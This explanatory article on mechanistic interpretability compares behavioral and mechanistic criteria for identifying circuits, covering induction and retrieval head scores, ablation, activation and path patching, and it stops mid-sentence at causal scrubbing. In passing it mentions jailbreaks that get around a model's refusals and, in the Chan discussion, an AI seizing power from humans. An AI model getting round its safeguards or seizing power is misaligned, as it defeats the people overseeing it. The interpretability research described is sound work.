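# Behavioral and Mechanistic Criteria for Identifying Circuits in Neural Networks

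## What do the behavioral and mechanistic criteria each require?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. Much of the work consists of finding circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that carry out a particular behavior, such as comparing two numbers or repeating an earlier phrase. To decide what a component is, some researchers use a behavioral criterion, which requires a characteristic pattern in what the component does. Others use a mechanistic criterion, which requires altering the component and observing the output until they can say what the component contributes and how. A component can meet the behavioral criterion without meeting the mechanistic one.

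The best-known example is the induction head. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) ran a small language model on a random sequence that repeated. If "river" followed "lamp" the first time, then when the model reaches "lamp" again, some of its components, called attention heads, attend to the earlier "river" and make "river" a likelier next word. Such a head can be defined by its behavior, as one that, on repeated text, attends to whatever followed the current word last time and raises that word's probability (the induction signature). It can also be defined by its mechanism, as the later half of a two-part process in which an earlier head records each word's predecessor and a later head uses those records to find what to copy (the induction circuit). The name "induction head" has been used for both.

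### What happens inside a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel, and usually a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

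All these components communicate through the residual stream, a running sum at each position that they read from and add to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and the other terms are the outputs of every attention layer and MLP block so far. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much one component's contribution raises or lowers a given logit. A component can also affect the logit indirectly, when a later component uses its output.

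Attention heads move information between positions, and each one does two separable jobs. To settle where to look, the head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it can see. It compares them and turns the results into weights that add up to one, which make up its attention pattern. To settle what to write, it passes the vectors at the attended positions through a second set of matrices. With $A_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $x_j$ for the vector at $j$, the head adds to the stream

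$$W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ do not depend on $W_O$ or $W_V$. Two heads can therefore attend to the same positions but write different outputs, so an attention pattern only partly describes what a head does.

In an early layer of the induction circuit, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the stream. The stream at "river" then holds both "river" and the information that "lamp" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, the second "lamp", and its keys from the previous-token information. The query matches the key at "river", so the head attends there and raises the logit for "river". Elhage and colleagues call the link between the heads K-composition because the earlier head's output shapes the later head's keys. They found induction heads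 only in models with at least two attention layers, since a single layer has no earlier head to supply the previous-token information.

We can draw a network's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component uses another's output. A circuit is a subgraph. The induction circuit includes the two attention heads, the edge between them, and the paths that connect them to the input tokens and the logits.

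### What each criterion asks for

The 2021 paper did not precisely define an induction head. In the follow-up *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the first paper, admitted they had been "a bit vague" because they had applied the name to heads with a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They replaced this usage with a behavioral criterion. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend back to the token that induction would suggest comes next, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Any head that does both qualifies, whatever its mechanism. They chose a behavioral criterion because they wanted to study large models with MLP blocks, where working out a mechanism from the weights is far harder. They then tried to show that in small models this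 definition coincides with the mechanistic one.

The behavioral criterion concerns what a component does, such as where an attention head attends. It counts as behavioral because the researcher only observes the head and learns nothing directly about why it attends where it does. The word is slightly odd here because seeing an attention pattern requires opening the model, whereas Barez and colleagues reserve "behavioural interpretability" for work that treats the entire model as a black box and examines only its inputs and outputs.

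The mechanistic criterion requires interventions that confirm both that the component causes the behavior and how it does so. For an induction head, the interventions must show that its keys depend on an earlier head's record of the preceding token, that its query carries the current token, and that its output copies the token it attends to. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the word to the idea of a causal mechanism, a function that turns some variables in a model into others. They also found the word used much more loosely, for any inspection of a model's internals or simply for the work of a particular research community, so a paper described as mechanistic may report only a behavioral signature.

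Convention partly determines how much of the mechanism a researcher has to explain. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a stricter standard, not widely adopted when they wrote, that requires a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, the induction head is only part of the path. A researcher would still have to explain how the model recognizes "ABABA" as a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting "B". The two-head account is incomplete even for the original toy model. Elhage and colleagues reported in a later correction to their paper that two of the model's induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Alexandre Variengien, who wrote *some common confusion about induction heads* after six months of interpretability work at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, thinks the two-head account is probably the best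 short description of those heads but leaves out many of the paths they use. He had also met many people who wrongly believed that somebody had worked out the mechanism in larger models, where researchers had only found heads that passed the behavioral test.

### Signature, causal effect, verified mechanism

Some evidence goes beyond observing an attention head's behavior but does not establish how the head works, and much of the confusion comes from overestimating what this evidence shows.

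A signature is a pattern in a component's attention or output that a researcher measures without altering the model. It shows that the component's activity correlates with the behavior. A causal effect is the change in the model's output when the researcher alters the component and holds the input fixed. The usual methods are ablation, which replaces the component's output with zero, an average, or a value from another input, and activation patching, which copies in an activation from another run. Verifying a mechanism requires a series of interventions, each aimed at a different step of a proposed account, with results that the account predicts and competing accounts do not.

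The induction circuit shows why an ablation test does not settle the mechanism. In the two-layer model, the induction heads rely totally on the previous-token head, so ablating either half of the circuit should break the copying. Both ablations would have much the same effect, although the previous-token head records which token came before each position, while an induction head searches those records for a match and copies the token it finds there. A test for the induction signature distinguishes the two, but only the later head passes, so the test misses half of the circuit. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point about attention patterns. They write that an induction head's own pattern is very informative, but that anyone who did not know about the composition would totally misunderstand what the previous-token head is for.

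Ablating an attention head can make a model's output worse for several reasons. The head might do the copying itself, pass something to a later head that does, or supply a background signal that later layers need to work well on any text.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the argument using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which ranks questions about association below questions about intervention and holds that evidence for the lower kind cannot answer the higher. Their example is a model refusing a request. If the activations in some layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, since earlier layers might encode another concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusals,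 the researcher can say that intervening there has this effect under the conditions tested, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards). They apply the same reasoning to circuits. If ablating a circuit changes the behavior, the researcher has shown an effect of that ablation on the chosen prompts, but has not yet shown that the behavior is implemented only in that circuit.

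An intervention can succeed through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work in which a patch reproduced an output through disconnected and dormant components. The patch did cause the output, but the explanation it seemed to support of how the unpatched model works was wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, in which an explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, in which its steps match the model's internal ones. When circuit researchers report "faithfulness", they usually mean how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's performance, which is behavioural faithfulness. A high score therefore does not show that the steps match.

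### The parallel in computer science

Computer scientists have long separated what a program computes from how it computes it. DeMeo (2021), in *The Agda Universal Algebra Library, Part 1*, explains the standard terms for this distinction using two sorting programs, merge sort and quick sort. Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Quick sort picks an element, moves smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, and repeats the process on each side. The two programs are extensionally equal because they always return the same output for the same input, but they are not intensionally equal because their internal definitions differ.

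The terms also apply to properties. In *Extensional collapse situations I*, Bucciarelli (2011) calls a property extensional if, whenever one program has it, every program that computes the same function has it too. For example, never returning an answer on the input 0 is extensional. Taking more than 100 steps on the input 0 is intensional, since a faster program for the same function may exist.

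The behavioral criterion is roughly extensional and the mechanistic one roughly intensional. Extensional equality requires agreement on every possible input, but a signature covers only the inputs that somebody chose, so two heads can agree on random tokens and differ on ordinary prose. The distinction between behavior and mechanism also depends on what one counts as output. Bucciarelli compares a program that returns "true" without looking at its input with one that checks the input and then returns "true" either way. They compute the same function unless the input's own computation never finishes, in which case the program that checks it never returns. Attention patterns are similarly ambiguous. For someone studying a single head, the pattern is part of the head's visible behavior, while for someone studying the whole model it is an internal detail that another model with identical outputs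 need not share.

### The case for each kind of definition

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, distinguished behavioral from mechanistic definitions in 2023, with induction heads as his first example. He thought people in AI safety often talked past each other because one side was using a behavioral definition of a term and the other a mechanistic one.

He argues for behavioral definitions mostly because they are easy to check, by running the model in particular situations and observing what it does, and hard to get wrong. They also still work when people are wrong about causes. People once explained fire as the escape of a substance called phlogiston. Defining fire as the hot, orange thing that cooks food still worked after oxidation replaced that explanation, while defining it by phlogiston made the mistake part of the definition. Sometimes the outward property is also the one that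 matters, as when an AI seizes power from humans, which counts as seizing power regardless of what happens inside the model.

Chan argued that mechanistic definitions generalize better. Someone who knows that a head works by matching information written by an earlier head can predict how it will handle somewhat different text and how various ablations will affect it. Heads that only pass the behavioral test may be running many other induction-like heuristics, so predictions about them are less reliable. Similarly, a programmer who knows that a program uses a quicksort that always picks the first element as its pivot can predict that it will be slow on a long list that is already in order, which she couldn't learn from a record of correct outputs. Chan also thought a shared mechanism was better evidence that a category is real, because it is easy to think up a high-level property that groups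 unlike things together.

Both arguments seem right, but a mechanistic definition has these benefits only if the mechanism is correct. Phlogiston theory, for example, proposed a mechanism for combustion that turned out to be wrong. A plausible but unverified mechanism is in one way worse than a behavioral signature alone, because it can lead people to make confident predictions about untested cases.

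The behavioral and mechanistic approaches also complement each other. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) grants that a model's success at some input-output function does not show how the model computes it, but calls the dichotomy between the two approaches misleading at best, because behavioral studies identify what needs explaining and suggest first sketches of a mechanism. The work on the two-layer model alternated between the two. Elhage and colleagues first noticed their heads because the weights showed unusually strong composition with an earlier head. Attention patterns on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel then suggested what the heads were for, and the researchers tested that guess more stringently with repeated random tokens. They worked out how the composition produced the copying only after that test.

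## How are heads identified by their attention and output?

Researchers find heads that meet a behavioral criterion by running the model on chosen text, recording where each head attends and what it outputs, and scoring each head. A few runs are enough to score every head. The best-known scores measure the induction signature, and researchers have since developed similar scores for other kinds of heads.

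### Scoring a head for induction

Olsson and colleagues split the signature of an induction head into prefix matching, which concerns where the head attends, and copying, which concerns what it writes. They score the two separately.

The prefix-matching test uses a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, written out four times in a row. Every token from the second copy onward has therefore appeared before. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention weight it gives to the tokens that followed the current token in earlier copies.

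Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a paper on how training data shapes induction heads, repeat the sequence only once, which makes the formula simple. With $L$ for the length of the sequence and $A_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the score is

$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1} A_{L+i,\;i+1}$$

The token at position $L+i$ repeats the one at position $i$, so $i+1$ is the position just after the match. The sum skips the last token of the second copy because no token follows its match within the first copy.

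Suppose the sequence is "lamp river stone cloud", written twice. The table gives invented attention weights for the first three tokens of the second copy, with positions in brackets.

| Attending from | lamp (1) | river (2) | stone (3) | cloud (4) | lamp (5) | river (6) | stone (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (5) | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – | – |
| river (6) | 0.15 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – |
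| stone (7) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The score is the average of the bold entries, (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.60. A head that attended equally to every token available to it would score about 0.17 here, and less than 0.01 on a repeated sequence of 100 tokens.

Averages along other diagonals of the same matrix identify other kinds of head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the language model GPT-2 small determines which person a sentence is about, used a sequence of 100 random tokens repeated once. It scored induction heads by their average attention from position $i$ to position $i-99$, duplicate-token heads by attention to $i-100$, where the same token first appeared, and previous-token heads by attention to $i-1$.

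The simplest measure of copying is the head's direct contribution to a token's logit. If $h(X)$ is the head's output on the sequence $X$, and $W_U[B]$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit for token $B$, the contribution is the dot product

$$\langle h(X),\, W_U[B]\rangle$$

*Interpretability in the Wild* used this measure. Olsson and colleagues used a ratio instead, which makes it easier to compare heads with large and small outputs. They compute the head's direct contribution $\ell_t$ to the logit of every token $t$, subtract the mean $\bar\ell$, and set anything negative to zero. They then ask how much of the remainder belongs to the attended token $B$. In simplified form, the score is

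$$\text{copying} = 2\,\frac{\max(0,\;\ell_B-\bar\ell)}{\sum_t \max(0,\;\ell_t-\bar\ell)} - 1$$

The copying score equals 1 if the head raises only the token it attends to and −1 if it raises only others. In the example, suppose the model's vocabulary has four words and that, at the second "lamp", the head adds 2.5 to the logit for "river", 0.9 for "lamp", −0.6 for "stone" and −0.8 for "cloud". The mean is 0.5, so "river" is 2.0 above it, "lamp" is 0.4 above it, and the other two are below it. The ratio is 2.0 / 2.4, or 0.83, and the copying score is 0.67.

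Olsson and colleagues test copying on random tokens that do not repeat, because they are checking only whether a head raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. If a head does this and also attends to the right token in repeated text, it will raise that token's logit. Their score includes only the head's direct effect on the logits, not its effects through later components.

Random tokens matter because, in ordinary prose, a head might attend to the right word for reasons other than repetition. For example, it might attend to an earlier word that would fit well next, even if that word had never followed the current one. In a random sequence no word fits better than another, so only the repetition can guide the head's attention. The details of the test can still distort the result. Olsson and colleagues put a start-of-sequence token before the repeated text because, without one, some heads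 that match prefixes on real text get anomalously low scores.

In small models made only of attention layers, the researchers could check both scores against the weights. The prefix-matching score correlated well with a measure of how strongly a head matches its current token against what previous-token heads have written. The copying score correlated well with how strongly the head's output matrices favor the token the head attends to. This is good evidence that the scores track something close to the two-head circuit in those models. Researchers most need the scores in large models, where this check is much harder.

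### Where to draw the line

Counting a model's induction heads with either score requires choosing a cutoff. Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of scores, with a clear subset of heads far above chance. The separation was sharper in their small models than in their large ones.

Some researchers fix a threshold for the score. In small Pythia models, Chen and colleagues treat a prefix-matching score of about 0.1 as early-training noise and a score of 0.4 to 0.5 as a sign that the head has learned to copy. Others go by rank. *Interpretability in the Wild* cites the rank of heads 5.5 and 6.9 (layer 5, head 5 and layer 6, head 9, counting from zero) as evidence. Both are in the top five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads for induction attention and in the top twenty for contribution to predicting the next token.

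A top-5% rule always returns 5% of the heads, even in a model that has no induction heads. A fixed threshold can correctly return none, but one that suits a particular model and sequence length may not suit others. The invented head above passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.65, and its attention weights don't determine which cutoff is right.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that fetch information from long documents. They hid a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asked a question that the sentence answers. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token belongs to the needle and the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. With $g_h$ for the tokens credited to head $h$ and $k$ for the tokens of the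 needle, the score is

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that gets credit for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over roughly 600 tests per model, with three needles, 20 context lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten positions in the haystack. They counted any head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. About 3% to 6% of heads qualified, while roughly 45% to 73% scored zero.

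A head can average 0.1 by copying a tenth of every needle or by copying all of one needle in ten. Wu and colleagues found both steady and selective heads. In a version of Llama 2 7B trained for long contexts, 12 heads copied at least one token in every context tested. Weaker heads were active only on particular phrases, such as the name of a park in a sentence about where to eat a sandwich.

This "copy-paste" criterion is weaker than the copying score for induction. It requires only that the model produced the token the head attended to. It doesn't measure the head's own output, so another head could have written the answer.

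Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the copying requirement altogether. They suspected that it missed heads that find relevant passages by meaning, and they scored each head by how much attention flows from the question to the passages that contain the answer:

$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t_q \in q}\;\sum_{t_d \in D^*} A_h^{\,t_q \to t_d}$$

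Here $q$ is the question, $D^*$ is the set of relevant passages, and $A_h^{\,t_q \to t_d}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from a question token to a passage token. They also replaced the artificial needles with 70 examples from LongMemEval, a test of memory over long chat histories.

The two scores are clearly related but pick out quite different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the two top-32 lists share only 8 heads and the two top-64 lists share 32, while random lists of the same sizes would share about 1 and 4. When Zhang and colleagues removed the top 32 heads by their own score, the model failed the needle test almost completely. Removing the top 32 by the older score did much less damage, although that score is derived from needle tests.

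Zhang and colleagues changed both the formula and the text, so some disagreement was expected. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) compares two scores based on needle tests. The first counts how often a head's largest attention weight falls anywhere on the needle when the model is about to answer. For the second, stricter score, Bayram gave the model the correct answer and measured attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. Neither is Wu and colleagues' original score, though Bayram meant the first as a quick stand-in for it.

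On the model OLMo-2-7B, the two scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.54, where 1 means they rank the heads in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Bayram also compared the top-ranked heads and found that 47% of the heads on either list were on both for OLMo, and 22% for Qwen2.5-7B. If the lists are of equal length, they share nearly two thirds of their heads on OLMo and just over a third on Qwen. The cutoff adds more uncertainty. At a default threshold of 0.1, Bayram detected 81 to 95 retrieval heads in OLMo, depending on the context lengths in the test.

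Bayram found that retrieval heads differ from other heads in the size of their query weights, in opposite directions on OLMo and Qwen. In each model, the direction of the difference was the same whichever score defined the heads. Claims about what retrieval heads are like on average may therefore be fairly safe, but whether a particular head counts as a retrieval head depends much more on which score is used.

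### Counting what the head writes

The scores for retrieval heads rely mostly on attention, so they largely miss what a head writes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer, the name "Yuki", has to be inferred from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Head A gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but writes nothing that favors "Yuki", while Head B gives it only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the logit for "Yuki". Head A would rank higher on an attention score. A copy-paste score wouldn't identify Head B either, because the word the head reads differs from the word the model outputs.

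Their score uses the amount that a head adds to the answer's logit from each position it reads. In the notation used earlier, with $u_y$ for the vector that produces the logit of the answer $y$, the contribution from position $j$ to the prediction at position $i$ is

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_y^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Each head's score is the sum of $\phi_j$ over the needle minus the contribution from the rest of the text, adjusted for length. The subtraction removes heads that favor the answer whichever tokens they attend to, for instance because the answer is a common word.

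To test how much the output term matters, Gema and colleagues built a control score that keeps the subtraction but uses only the attention weights. They removed the top heads by each score, replacing the heads' queries with averages, and measured how well six models still answered questions of this kind. They used ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of an answer with that of the correct one. On Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 heads by the full score lowered performance from 0.401 to 0.000, compared with 0.148 for the attention-only score. On Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.077 and 0.346. The two scores did about equally well on two other models, and on Gemma-3-27B the attention-only score did better at larger numbers of heads. With 20 heads removed, it lowered performance to 0.118, while the full score left it at 0.369. Including the output therefore makes a score more reliable across models,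 but not better in every case.

Chen and colleagues got a similar result for induction heads on a different task, which was to find the training examples that most encourage an induction head to form. One version of their method scored each example by its estimated effect on where the head attends, and another by its effect on how much the head adds to the logit of the token it should copy. The attention-only version worked less well when they trained models with extra copies of the chosen examples. This suggests that a head's attention pattern leaves out a good part of what makes it an induction head, but it does not directly show that attention ranks heads badly, because the experiment tested how to select training data.

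Scores that include the output usually count only what a head adds to the logits directly, so a head that acts mainly through later heads scores low. Gema and colleagues found their top-scoring heads concentrated in late layers in most of their Qwen models and in Gemma-3-27B, and they considered whether counting only direct contributions was the reason. They saw the same pattern with other methods in the models they checked.

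### Random tokens and ordinary text

A better formula does not help if the test text is unrepresentative. Alexandre Variengien argued in 2023 that a head's score on repeated random tokens is weak evidence of what it does on natural text. He suspected that some heads use all the regularities of real writing to process context in complicated ways. Random tokens remove those regularities and leave induction as the only useful thing such a head can do, so it passes the test through a behavior that may be a small part of its normal work. Olsson and colleagues had themselves described heads that pass the test and also track the matching word across translations of a sentence, even where the word order differs, which nobody could have predicted from the scores.

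Variengien's main example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "Then, Tom and Anna went to the station. Tom gave a ring to", GPT-2 small uses a circuit of attention heads to predict "Anna". He pointed out that four of these heads (5.5, 6.9, 9.6 and 9.9) are in the model's top 10% for both prefix matching and copying, so all four qualify as induction heads by the behavioral criterion. But they play two roles in the circuit. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 help detect that "Tom" has appeared twice and pass this information through intermediate heads to 9.6 and 9.9, which copy "Anna" to the output. The copying score is meant to find heads that affect the logits directly, but on this task 5.5 and 6.9 act through other heads.

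The test can also miss heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that head 0.10 helps the circuit detect repeated names, but it did not stand out on the duplicate-token test with random sequences. On ordinary web text, the head mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to an earlier appearance. Random sequences contain few names, so they rarely trigger this behavior.

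Variengien and his colleagues also looked for heads that depend on distant context, without assuming that induction was involved. For each head in GPT-2 small, they replaced the distant part of its input with text from an unrelated document and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads depended heavily on distant context but had low induction scores. The researchers did not know what those heads were doing, or whether it resembled induction.

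A single head can also have several roles. For example, a four-layer attention-only model can complete Python docstrings, which describe a function's arguments. Suppose a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has already described "load" and "size" on lines that begin with ":param". After the next ":param", the model should write "files". There, head 1.4 attends to "size", the word that followed the previous ":param", as an induction head would. Within the function's definition, the same head attends from the comma after "size" back to "size", as a previous-token head would. The circuit uses both behaviors. A later analysis of 5,000 prompts found many more simple behaviors in this head. This head may not be unusual, since researchers who examined every head in GPT-2 small estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles.

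One remedy is to score heads on ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) did this with Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 and found that the paper's induction score still missed looser forms of induction, because it counts only exact matches between tokens. In a poem, for example, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matched on the rhyme and then copied what came next, as an ordinary induction head does after an exact match.

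Luger and colleagues also re-examined a head that earlier work had identified as measuring the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, the head also connected the pieces of long words, and it connected the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not seen in the attention patterns. They concluded that a head's behavior across all text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

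### Scores as a way to find candidates

One reply is that a high score is only a reason to look at a head more closely. Variengien himself thought that Olsson and colleagues chose continuous scores because they meant them as indicators, and he considered the scores a good way to detect heads that may be involved in processing context. Some researchers use the scores this way. Tom Lieberum, whose comments appear in Olsson and colleagues' paper, applied the criterion to public models and reported finding "potential induction heads". Luger and colleagues sort heads by induction score to decide which to inspect, then read the attention patterns and trace what each head responds to and writes.

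This defense of the scores seems fair, but it does not cover every use of them. When a paper counts the heads above a cutoff, it is using the score to define a class, and disagreements between scores become disagreements about which heads belong. Even as a search tool, a score is better at finding candidates than at ruling heads out. Further study can reveal that a head scored high for the wrong reason, but researchers may never further examine a head like 0.10, which scored low on random tokens.

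## How is a circuit's causal mechanism tested?

Researchers use interventions to test whether the model relies on an attention head and how the head finds the right token, because a high induction score shows neither. The simplest interventions show only that a component affects the model's behavior. More demanding ones show what information the component carries, which later components use that information, and whether the evidence supports a proposed account of the mechanism.

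Every test needs a number, $M$, that measures how well the model performs the behavior. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right token minus the logit of a wrong one. Another is the loss, which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability.

### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output and measures how much performance falls. With $h(x)$ for the component's output on input $x$, and $f(x;\,h \leftarrow \tilde h)$ for the model's output when $\tilde h$ takes the place of $h(x)$, the effect is

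$$s(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x;\,h \leftarrow \tilde h)\big)$$

The three usual kinds of ablation differ only in the replacement:

- Zero ablation deletes the output, so $\tilde h = 0$.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference texts, so $\tilde h = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[h(x')]$.
- Resampling ablation uses the component's output on another text drawn at random, so $\tilde h = h(x')$.

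Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output. Later components may depend on the head's average output, so deleting it can do damage unrelated to the behavior. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that zero ablation gave noisy results and uses mean ablation instead, which removes only what varies across the reference texts.

The choice of reference texts determines what the ablation removes. The study used sentences such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the station. Tom gave a ring to", where the model has to detect that "Tom" appears twice. Every such sentence repeats a name, so an average over these sentences would preserve that information, and the model would still have part of what it needs after the ablation. The study instead averaged over sentences with the same wording but three different names.

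### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablating a set of components tests whether the behavior needs them. Ablating everything else tests whether they are enough. Barez and colleagues give a score for each. With $S$ for the set, $\bar S$ for the rest of the model, and averages over many inputs,

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[M(f(x;\,S \leftarrow \tilde h))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[M(f(x))\big]} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[M(f(x;\,\bar S \leftarrow \tilde h))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[M(f(x))\big]}$$

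Suppose the model's average logit difference is 4. If ablating a circuit lowers it to 1, the circuit's necessity is 0.75. If the circuit alone produces a difference of 2, its sufficiency is 0.5.

A component can score high on necessity and low on sufficiency, or the reverse. In the induction circuit, copying requires both the previous-token head and the induction head, so each head is necessary but neither is sufficient. If a model had two complete induction circuits that could each do the copying alone, each circuit would be sufficient but neither would be necessary.

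Circuit researchers usually use "faithfulness" to mean something close to the sufficiency score, although some call a circuit faithful only if it passes both tests. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each score with that of a random component set of the same size. They also note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in a behavior.

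### Activation patching

Ablation removes information, while activation patching moves it from one run of the model to another. To patch an activation, the researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies a component's activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output moves toward the first run's answer.

For example, a model that has read "lamp river stone lamp" should predict "river", and one that has read "lamp cloud stone lamp" should predict "cloud". If copying a head's output at the final "lamp" from the first run into the second switches the prediction to "river", that output carries the identity of the token to copy. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two inputs, the usual score is

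$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M\big(f(x_2;\,h \leftarrow h(x_1))\big) - M\big(f(x_2)\big)}{M\big(f(x_1)\big) - M\big(f(x_2)\big)}$$

Let $M$ be the logit of "river" minus the logit of "cloud". If $M$ is 3 on the first input, −3 on the second and 1.5 after the patch, the recovery is (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Recovery can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes erratic when $M$ is similar on the two inputs, because the denominator is close to zero.

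Patching can reveal a component's effect only if its activation differs between the two inputs. Both sequences above repeat "lamp", so a component that only detects the repetition will have much the same activation in both runs, and patching it will change little or nothing. To find that component, the researcher needs a second input without a repeat.

### Path patching

A head writes to the residual stream, where any later component can use its output. Activation patching combines all those uses. Path patching isolates one of them by changing the head's output only where a chosen component reads it. If $e_{ij}$ is the connection from component $i$ to component $j$, the effect of that connection is

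$$s_{ij}(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x;\,e_{ij} \leftarrow \tilde h)\big)$$

In the induction circuit, a researcher could replace the previous-token head's contribution to the induction head's keys while leaving its contribution to the queries and values unchanged. If copying then fails, the keys depend on the earlier head, as the two-head account requires.

*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced the technique for single connections between heads. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes through a network by giving every route its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. The network computes

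$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times on the right because there are four routes from input to output. Labeling the copies separately gives

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four copies are the same, this is the original network. To test the claim that the second layer ignores the first layer's output, the researcher sets $x_3$ to a different input and keeps the other three. If the claim is right, the output will not change.

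A hypothesis about a circuit is then a list of the routes that matter. The researcher feeds the original input $x_r$ to those routes and a different input $x_c$ to all the others, and measures how far the result, $G_H(x_r, x_c)$, is from the original output. With $\delta$ for the size of the difference,

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(G(x_r),\, G(x_c))\big]}$$

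A score of 0% means the hypothesis does no better than the claim that no route matters, and 100% means the output never changes. The score can be misleadingly high when $\delta$ is a difference in loss. If a model is usually right and confident, an entirely different input makes its loss very large, so even a poor hypothesis scores well by comparison.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a test of localization, meaning that it tests which parts of the network matter but not what those parts compute. For example, it can show that the induction head's keys depend on the previous-token head without showing that the previous-token head passes on the identity of the preceding token.

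Large models have too many connections to patch by hand. Barez and colleagues describe two ways to automate the search. Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) works backward from the output, patches each connection in turn and drops those whose effect is below a threshold. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying the change in each connection's activation by the gradient of $M$, which is the rate at which $M$ responds to small changes:

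$$s_{ij}(x) \approx \big(a_{ij}(x) - a_{ij}(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the activation that the connection carries, and $x'$ is the altered input. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but it relies on a linear approximation, which can be inaccurate when a component responds nonlinearly or when several connections interact.

### Causal scrubbing

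Causal scrubbing tests claims about what each component carries. The researcher first states which aspect of the input matters to each component. She then replaces the component's activation with its activation on another input that agrees in that aspect and may differ in every other:

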